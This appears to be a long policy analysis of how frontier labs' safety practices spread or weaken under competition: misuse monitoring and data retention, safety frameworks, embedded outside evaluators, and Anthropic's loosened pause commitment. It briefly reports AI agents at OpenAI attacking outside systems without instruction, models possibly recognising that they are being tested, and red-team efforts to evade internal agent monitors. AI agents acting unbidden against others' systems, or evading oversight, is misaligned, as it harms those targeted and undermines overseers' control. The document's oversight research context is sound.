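| | Anthropic's June rule | EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer | Customer |
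| Who controls the encryption keys | The customer only if eligible and if it chooses to | Customer | Customer |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, unless they share it |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | Customer | Customer, with a limited signal to OpenAI |

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and need people to handle the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company's security team now has to staff the alert queue itself.

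"Zero retention" has become a somewhat misleading name, because the conversations still exist. An automated system can detect a pattern over several weeks only if someone keeps a record of those weeks. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now separates "Legacy ZDR" from "EFS ZDR" for this reason. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether the term covers metadata and safety signals as well as conversations.

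### Whether buyers weakened the safeguard

Anthropic's August report described retention as essential, but on September 1 the company gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. Pogorelec reported the launch of a public beta of EFS on November 25, about twelve weeks later, when customers on Microsoft's Foundry platform were still waiting for it. During that period, customers with the exemption could use one of the world's most capable models without the monitoring that Anthropic had said was necessary to catch sophisticated attacks.

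The exemption was limited, though. Fable kept its extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, as well as the checks on individual requests. Despite CX Today's headline, Anthropic's announcement extended the exemption only to Fable, not to the less restricted Mythos. Keeping the rule might not have protected outsiders much better either. If a bank had moved its sensitive work to a rival that monitored less, a criminal with the bank's credentials could have misused the rival's model with less risk of detection.

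The permanent changes are harder to judge. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could examine a suspicious conversation themselves. Under EFS, review is fully automated and the alert goes to the customer. A company will probably investigate stolen credentials promptly because it is one of the victims. It has less reason to be thorough if one of its own employees is attacking somebody else, and it might prefer to handle the matter quietly. In theory, OpenAI's design handles this problem better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can suspend the account.

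An attack might also involve several customers. For example, a criminal group could steal credentials from ten companies and use each company's account for one stage of an operation. Each company's logs would then contain evidence of only one stage. Anthropic says EFS connects activity across sessions and accounts, but does not specify in its announcement whether the system can compare one company's activity with another's.

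Even so, there is a good case that the dispute improved safety overall. Before June, zero-retention customers had no monitoring across requests. As they adopt EFS, they will gain it while keeping control of their data. Without EFS, customers who had refused the June rule and stayed on older models would not have received this protection. In a statement that Anthropic published, Wells Fargo said EFS was exactly what it had asked for, with the logs in its own environment and Anthropic running the detection. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but the bank's reasons are specific and plausible.

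Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considered OpenAI's similar design feasible because security teams have long worked with derived signals, but saw verification as the hard part. In their announcements, neither lab says what share of multi-session attacks its system catches. Without that figure for both these systems and the June rule, people outside the labs can't tell how much detection customers gave up in exchange for control.

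The second reading seems closer to the truth: buyers forced a design that serves both privacy and monitoring, though with a temporary gap and some loss of outside scrutiny. They accepted the safeguard once it came in a less burdensome form, but this doesn't show that they would give something up to protect strangers. The monitoring also protects them from thieves and misbehaving agents, and once the exemption ends, they will apparently have to accept either EFS or the original retention rule to use the strongest models.

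That result is still relevant to other safeguards because buyers may object to how a precaution works rather than to its purpose. A lab that finds out which one they object to can sometimes resolve the objection and keep the protection.

### Thompson's argument about Anthropic's mission

In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written six days after the retention rule took effect, the technology analyst Thompson (2026) gives a less flattering explanation of how the company handles such conflicts. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that a first version of Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. It then released Fable, a version with guardrails, and someone soon found a way around them. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and Anthropic complied by disabling both Fable and Mythos for every customer. It argued publicly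 that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Thompson asked why a company that considered Mythos so dangerous would release Fable, and why it would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Part of the answer is economic. The labs have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, soon imitate and offer cheaply. If models become interchangeable, whoever controls the relationship with users will hold the most valuable position, so a lab has a strong reason not to hold back its best product for long.

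Any lab faces that pressure, but Thompson thinks Anthropic is unusual in how it justifies its response. Because the company believes in its own commitment to safety, it feels free to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the government. This argument doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to be insincere, though Thompson sympathises with cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing. If employees believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, they can count almost anything that keeps it there as a safety measure. The co-founder who argued against failing nobly had reasoned similarly.

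The temporary exemption for Fable fits this account well. Anthropic called a safeguard essential, customers objected and OpenAI made a competing offer, and within weeks Anthropic suspended the safeguard for eligible customers. A company convinced that it must stay ahead could easily decide that losing the banks would be worse for safety than a few months without logs. That might be correct, but the company could use the same reasoning to justify further concessions.

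Anthropic's decision to introduce the rule is the best argument against the view that its belief in its mission simply licenses whatever is profitable. If that view were right, Anthropic would have left zero retention alone. The rule gave customers a reason to leave and OpenAI a sales pitch, and Anthropic acknowledged the danger to its business in its own risk report. It then designed a system that leaves the logs with customers, and it doesn't charge for the monitoring, as one would expect if it mainly wanted to detect misuse rather than exploit the logs commercially.

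Thompson could accept all of this and still be right about the danger, since a sincere company can misjudge how much its commercial success benefits everyone else. EFS is not a hard test of his view, because Anthropic found a design that gave its customers most of what they wanted. A harder test would be a safeguard that OpenAI refuses to adopt and that large customers would dislike however it was designed. If Thompson is right, Anthropic would sooner or later find a principled reason to drop it.

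## Which safety practices rivals copied, and what made them

Anthropic and OpenAI designed misuse monitoring to fit business customers' privacy rules, and both gave those customers' needs as the reason. Practices that mainly protect people other than those customers have also spread between labs, but the labs usually give different reasons for adopting them.

### How to tell whether a lab copied

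Adoption dates can rule out copying if the supposed follower moved first, but they cannot prove it. Similar wording is better evidence of copying, unless the labs had the same advisers. A lab's own explanation is the most direct evidence of its motive, although few companies would admit copying a competitor because they were losing sales.

The table applies this to the main practices, using the dates of the labs' own announcements. Delays run from the first adopter's date.

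| Practice | First adopter | Follower | Delay | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | 3 months | Yes, it led to biology safeguards in 2025 |
| | | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 8 months | Yes, in the same way |
| | | Meta, February 2025 | 17 months | Unclear; the first version left out loss of control |
| | | xAI, February 2025 (draft) | 17 months | Doubtful; one threshold was very lenient |
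| Stronger safeguards for biology-capable models | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | 8 weeks | Yes, but OpenAI had started earlier |
| | | Google DeepMind, August 2025 | 10 weeks | Yes |
| Embedded outside assessors | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | 1 month | Partly; access is narrower |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Unclear; OpenAI did it for biology by August 2025 | Moonshot, October 2026, for cyberattacks | At least 14 months | Partly; the model remains a capable hacker |

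### Frontier safety frameworks

OpenAI followed Anthropic fastest. In October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published the RSP, OpenAI announced that it was writing its own policy, and in December it released the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The two documents work in much the same way, and Google DeepMind's framework also uses thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Dario Amodei recalls that the three leading labs all had a framework within a few months. He is right about OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took a little longer, at eight months.

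The frameworks have enough in common that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, publishes a comparison of their shared elements. But rivals could have learned the approach from the same people Anthropic did, rather than from Anthropic itself. METR began inside the research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, the outsider Anthropic first looked to for the idea.

Governments probably did more than Anthropic's example to bring about the later adoptions. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. Its guidance recommended "responsible capability scaling", an approach very similar to the RSP. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the third summit, in Paris in February 2025.

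Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, which had made the Seoul promise, released its own a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft at about the same time. The summit deadlines explain this timing much better than customer demand does, because businesses had no reason to become interested in safety frameworks just before a summit.

Anthropic's example could still have influenced what governments asked for, since they can more easily demand a document from every lab once one lab has written it. In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic said its policy was the first of its kind and welcomed similar commitments from more than 16 companies. It also called on governments to enforce the transparency of these plans, so it evidently did not expect competition to be enough.

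The number of frameworks continued to grow, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But the frameworks varied a lot in quality. Meta's first version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. xAI promised to revise its draft within three months and took about six. Under the revised version, a model could lie in 49 percent of cases and still pass a test of honesty under pressure, so xAI's imitation was almost purely nominal, at least for that risk.

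### Safeguards for biology-capable models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The protections included filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, and Google DeepMind did so in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

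Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards after their own tests could not exclude that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is almost exactly what an if-then commitment is supposed to produce. So the frameworks at these three labs affected what the labs did, even though customers, who gain little from such filters, do not seem to have asked for them.

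It is less clear that OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the safeguards themselves. Eight weeks is a short time to build, test and release filters in response to a competitor's. OpenAI had also equipped its o3 and o4-mini models with a monitor for biological and chemical threats in April 2025, about five weeks before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The simplest explanation is that the leading models reached a similar level of skill in biology at about the same time, and each lab's tests detected it.

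Anthropic may still have contributed indirectly. If its RSP led OpenAI to write a framework in 2023, and that framework led OpenAI to prepare for biology-capable models, then a practice Anthropic started changed a rival's behaviour two years later. Laws explain the timing less well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, after both OpenAI's first monitor and Anthropic's release, although labs knew it was coming.

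Not every company adopted these safeguards. Mistral made the Seoul promise, yet Mistral Large 3 refused almost none of the clearly harmful biology requests in the tests by Weidener and colleagues. Joining an industry commitment therefore doesn't guarantee that a company's models will have the safeguard that matters most to outsiders.

### Embedded outside assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a lab with something like an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might be needed. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version shortly before release. By then the lab might have been using the model internally for months, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere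 the model runs. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, hoped to become an embedded assessor itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already using outside testers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-4 and an early Claude model together in March 2023. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests before release since GPT-4. In February 2026, METR began a pilot study of the AI agents that labs use internally, covered in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. So labs didn't need Anthropic's example to adopt outside evaluation. Later in 2026, Anthropic added a promise of much deeper and more permanent access.

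In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and asked governments to require the other labs to do the same. The commitment followed an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked computer systems without being told to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei argued that every frontier lab should act as if the incident had happened to it.

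*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment on September 12. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded with the same pledge that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the pledge as "employee-like access", the phrase Amodei had used.

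This is the clearest case of imitation in the record. OpenAI followed Anthropic's announcement within a day, in nearly the same words, though no law required it to. But customers could hardly have caused this, because they had no time to react. Altman may have worried that they would react later, but he also had more immediate reasons to act, since OpenAI's agents had caused the incident and the press was covering it heavily.

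Employees had also been pressing for more caution. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement did not ask for embedded assessors, but John Schulman, who signed it, wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. Amodei took his essay's central phrase from the statement and linked to it, which is good evidence that employees influenced at least one lab's leader.

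### From pledge to practice

On September 29 the labs signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it included independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote more critically that the government's terms were for the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

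The Accord led Meta and xAI to promise outside audits 17 days after Anthropic's pledge. Neither had published a safety framework in the eight months between Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Seoul summit, when there was no government deadline. But promising an audit is much easier than undergoing one, and only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have announced embedded assessors so far.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began first. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders with deep access could examine that material and publish their conclusions. The company mentioned the Accord and its own September commitment, but did not describe the arrangement as a customer demand.

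OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details come from Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz and NPR.

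| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Contact with employees | The company encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Free contact only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
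| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Information learned in conversation | Under the same redaction rules | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Right to criticise the limits | METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how the limits affect its conclusions |

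The other assessors at OpenAI have even more specific tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. METR will look for misconduct that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

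Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors who cannot see what employees discuss with each other may not know which questions to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

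In substance, OpenAI copied part of the practice. Outsiders will see unreleased models and training records that few people outside a lab have ever examined, and they can publish unfavourable findings, but they won't have the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning what Altman had promised on September 12. If the Accord has become OpenAI's standard, the company is now following a government version of the practice that is less demanding than its rival's.

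Anthropic's version has limits too. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, makes the sensible point that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

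Assessors that work with several labs can carry practices from one to another, whether or not customers know about the assessments. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, according to METR's list of its work. METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI, and the two organisations plan another.

### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

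The best candidate for a copied safety practice outside the United States comes from Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent.

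Moonshot therefore gave up only about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made, and the new model was still far better at hacking than its last one. Even that reduction may not last, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the missing knowledge back in.

American labs had tried this kind of safeguard before. OpenAI filtered dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Moonshot could have copied the idea or arrived at it independently. A lab that publishes weights cannot monitor how people use its model or cut off an attacker, so removing dangerous knowledge before release is one of the few precautions it can take.

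Customer demand seems an unlikely cause, since a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to companies that buy it to test their own defences. Customers may still have mattered indirectly. Most of what American businesses spend on open models now goes to Chinese developers, and Moonshot could fear that a serious attack would lead the American government to restrict its models. In that case, it would be protecting its access to customers, even though none of them had asked for the safeguard. Moonshot's stated reason, limiting misuse, neither supports nor rules out this explanation.

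### What the labs say about customers

No frontier lab appears to have publicly named customers as its reason for adopting a safety framework, a biology filter or an embedded assessor. This is weaker evidence against customer influence than it seems, because a company would be embarrassed to admit becoming safer only to win back sales. But labs do mention customers when a practice protects customers, as both labs did with misuse monitoring.

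In both 2024 and 2026, Dario Amodei ranked customers behind employees as an influence on rivals, though he has good reason to emphasise the commercial rewards of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when a few recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He says this "sometimes" happens with customers or the media too.

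Amodei does not name the companies or the practices here, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. His ranking is still plausible. A researcher choosing between two labs often understands what an interpretability team or a safety framework does, and may care about other people's safety as well as salary. Labs also compete for a small number of these researchers, so they notice when they lose one and can ask why, whereas purchasing departments rarely explain their choices as clearly.

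When OpenAI began to lose business customers, it discussed at length what it needed to change. Fortune (2025) attributed Anthropic's popularity with businesses to its coding tools and its reputation for safety. In the same article, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, talked about getting more companies to adopt OpenAI's products.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, was blunter at a company-wide meeting in March 2026. Simo told staff that OpenAI could not afford to be distracted by "side quests" and had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses, according to remarks The Decoder quotes from a Wall Street Journal report. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* adds that Simo called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call". The Information separately reported the message, and Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* similarly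 describes a company refocusing on business customers.

These remarks are valuable evidence because Simo was speaking to employees, not the public. They show that a rival had noticed Anthropic's success and wanted to learn from it, which is most of the fourth step in the customer chain. But in the remarks these outlets quote, Simo talks about products and customers and does not attribute that success to safety, even though the Pentagon dispute had recently shown how much some users cared about Anthropic's limits.

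OpenAI's investments fit the remarks. In May 2026, when Ramp's figures first put Anthropic ahead, OpenAI launched a company to place its engineers inside client organisations. Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) reports that 19 outside firms backed it with more than $4 billion. OpenAI also bought Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers, to staff it from the start. These moves copy Anthropic's focus on business customers without requiring a safer model.

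OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's position when it amended its Pentagon contract after a public backlash, so customers can sometimes get a vendor to respond to concerns about third-party safety. But that was a highly visible political dispute. OpenAI seems to have concluded that Anthropic was winning because of coding and sales, not its less visible safety practices, and most of the surveys and spending data suggest that it was right.

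### Adler's criticism and the role of law

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition improves some things. When customers complain that a model is unreliable, its developer hurries to fix it, and once one lab finds a solution, its rivals come under pressure to find one too. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every relevant developer adopts practices that are safe enough, which he calls the adoption problem.

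Adler's main example is Meta, which published its framework about 17 months after Anthropic. He wrote that if this is a race, it is not a very fast one. In July 2024, before it had a framework, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, its most capable model at the time. Nobody could have recalled the weights if the model had proved dangerous. Llama 3.1 caused no catastrophe, but a similar delay with a much stronger model might contribute to one.

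The least careful developers are also the least likely to copy others' safety practices. METR lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, but its evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all from 2025, had no company involvement. More than two years of cooperation between METR and the leading American labs had not made such cooperation universal. DeepSeek and Qwen may not have refused to take part, since evaluators don't need permission to test a model whose weights are public.

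Adler concluded that a race to the top has to go together with "lifting up the floor", or making sure even the least careful developers meet a minimum standard. Anthropic's supporters can answer that the race helps lift the floor. A lab that voluntarily adopts a practice shows that it is feasible and what it costs, and gives legislators a text to work from. Labs that copy the practice then have less reason to oppose a law requiring it.

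Government action seems to have helped spread safety frameworks. Governments turned the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into a commitment at the Seoul summit, and the EU's code of practice later asked developers for a safety and security framework. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. According to The Decoder, Anthropic supported both state laws and a similar one in Illinois.

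It is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed to this legislation. Legislators could have borrowed from aviation, nuclear power or the academic literature, and concern about AI was growing anyway. Still, the documents these laws require closely resemble the labs' own, so the evidence of influence goes beyond timing.

The order of events also weakens the customer explanation. Meta and xAI adopted frameworks under a government deadline, and later laws made such documents compulsory for large developers. A lab that publishes one in 2026 may be following Anthropic, keeping its Seoul commitment or complying with California law. Only frameworks adopted before those obligations offer much evidence of what competition achieves alone, and among the major rivals, only OpenAI's and possibly Google DeepMind's were.

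Companies that most need voluntary rules can still reject them. When the EU published its voluntary AI code in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it, xAI agreed only to the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the binding parts of the EU's AI Act, but the code was supposed to show companies how.

A law modelled on the labs' practices may also have their weaknesses. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but largely lets them choose the thresholds. A developer whose thresholds were as lenient as xAI's limit on lying could comply without becoming much safer. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar flaw.

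Anthropic's own proposals now go beyond published frameworks. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasted how fast AI advances with how slowly political institutions act. The Decoder reports that he no longer considered transparency laws sufficient and wanted qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block a model, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. By November, he also wanted the law to require embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had begun using about a month earlier.

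These proposals leave open which developers a law should cover. According to Lawfare, SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply many of their provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei defends such exemptions because small companies are unlikely to build frontier models, while start-ups dispute that the exemptions spare them the burden. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a lab that earns little because it gives its models away could fall below the limit and still release one that helps someone make a weapon.

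## Safety commitments loosened because rivals did not match them

Anthropic wrote the first frontier safety framework, and rivals and legislators borrowed from it. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the framework's most demanding promise, mainly because it did not expect its competitors to make a similar one. Competition can therefore weaken a careful lab's standards as well as strengthen its rivals'.

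### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If a model was about to reach a danger threshold before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop until they were.

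Anthropic widened the exception to its safety commitments over time. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the American government to regulate.

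The commitment already depended on what rivals did before 2026, but that condition appeared only in a footnote. Many people read the commitment as binding anyway, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy drops the promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other labs from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing filters, access controls and security measures against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic recommends the measures in the second group but does not promise to follow them alone. They now include security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights.

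Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic's old policy set strict requirements for future models and let the company lower them if rivals were lax. The new policy starts with weaker requirements, which Anthropic will raise only if rivals raise theirs or it has a clear lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one lab stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace. It adds that the lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore reacting to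 what rivals might do, rather than to sales it had already lost by being careful.

Anthropic's second reason for loosening its commitments was that reaching a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, meaning the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a much higher one.

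A critic could fairly say that Anthropic moved the threshold just as its models approached it. But it published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage even though it had decided the model was below the threshold, so it had not simply avoided the work.

### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, sets out how Anthropic's duties depend on other labs. The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress.

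| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
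| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two rivals were all a few months from a highly capable model, and only one rival had strong safeguards, the policy would not require a delay. The first commitment would not apply because Anthropic would have no clear lead, and the second would not apply because the other rival lacked strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and clarified in April that it remains free to do so.

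If the careless rival dropped out, the second commitment would apply again. So one lab with weak safeguards can release Anthropic from its duty to wait, no matter how careful the others are.

The third commitment is close to a written version of the race to the top, since it requires Anthropic to copy a safer rival. Williams and Freund welcome it and hope other companies will make it too. But it covers only safeguards that cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and it might be hard to apply because labs rarely publish enough about their safeguards for others to compare them. The appendix does not mention customers.

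### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, alignment and other safety work. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will grade its progress publicly. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. Anthropic must say so if it thinks the danger is high in absolute terms, even if its own models add little to the risk other labs already create. If the comparison with other labs plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission.

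Outside review of the reports is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable and mostly decides whether the redactions are that serious. Since April, however, the Trust has been able to demand a review of any report, and the reviewers need its approval. The embedded evaluators that arrived in October have much more access than these rules require.

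By April Anthropic had completed one of the roadmap's first goals, an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Two months later it introduced the 30-day retention rule that its business customers disliked so much. It seems likely that the report led to the rule, though Anthropic has not said so. If it did, the roadmap helped produce a safeguard that hurt the company commercially.

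Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because it is honest. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they see the revision as a smaller loss than some other critics do. Their main reservations are that the company still largely evaluates itself and that, by its own logic, it should have pushed harder for regulation.

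Semafor quotes a member of Anthropic's board defending the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to break free when he heard the Sirens, and a lab that expects commercial pressure to grow has a similar reason to bind itself in advance.

The revision seems to trade a strong public warning for more disclosure. Governments and the public could hardly ignore a lab that stopped training because of its own policy. They will pay much less attention to a report in which a company rates the risk as high and explains why it is continuing. But outsiders now learn about models they would otherwise know nothing about, and none of the existing protections became weaker. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether regulators, employees or customers act on what they read.

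### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had added its own clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first do four things:

1. Confirm that the risk landscape has really changed.
2. Publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. Judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
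4. Keep its safeguards more protective.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time. The public acknowledgement is a useful check because OpenAI could not lower its standards quietly. The last two conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60 percent. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, blocking 61 percent would be enough. The third condition is meant to prevent such a drop, but OpenAI could argue that criminals would use the rival's model anyway, so weakening its own filters would add little risk. Every lab with a similar clause could make the same argument about the same rival.

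OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company was still applying the framework when it assessed Astra in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for its newer practices, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

Google DeepMind's framework was also conditional. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one lab used them. It also said that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's split a year later between company plans and industry recommendations looks very similar. Anthropic, the safety-branded vendor, may have followed a rival here, although the argument is obvious enough for both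 to have reached it separately.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. There is little sign of this so far. The next version of Google DeepMind's framework, in April 2026, was better overall and included a higher security standard, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which also criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement.

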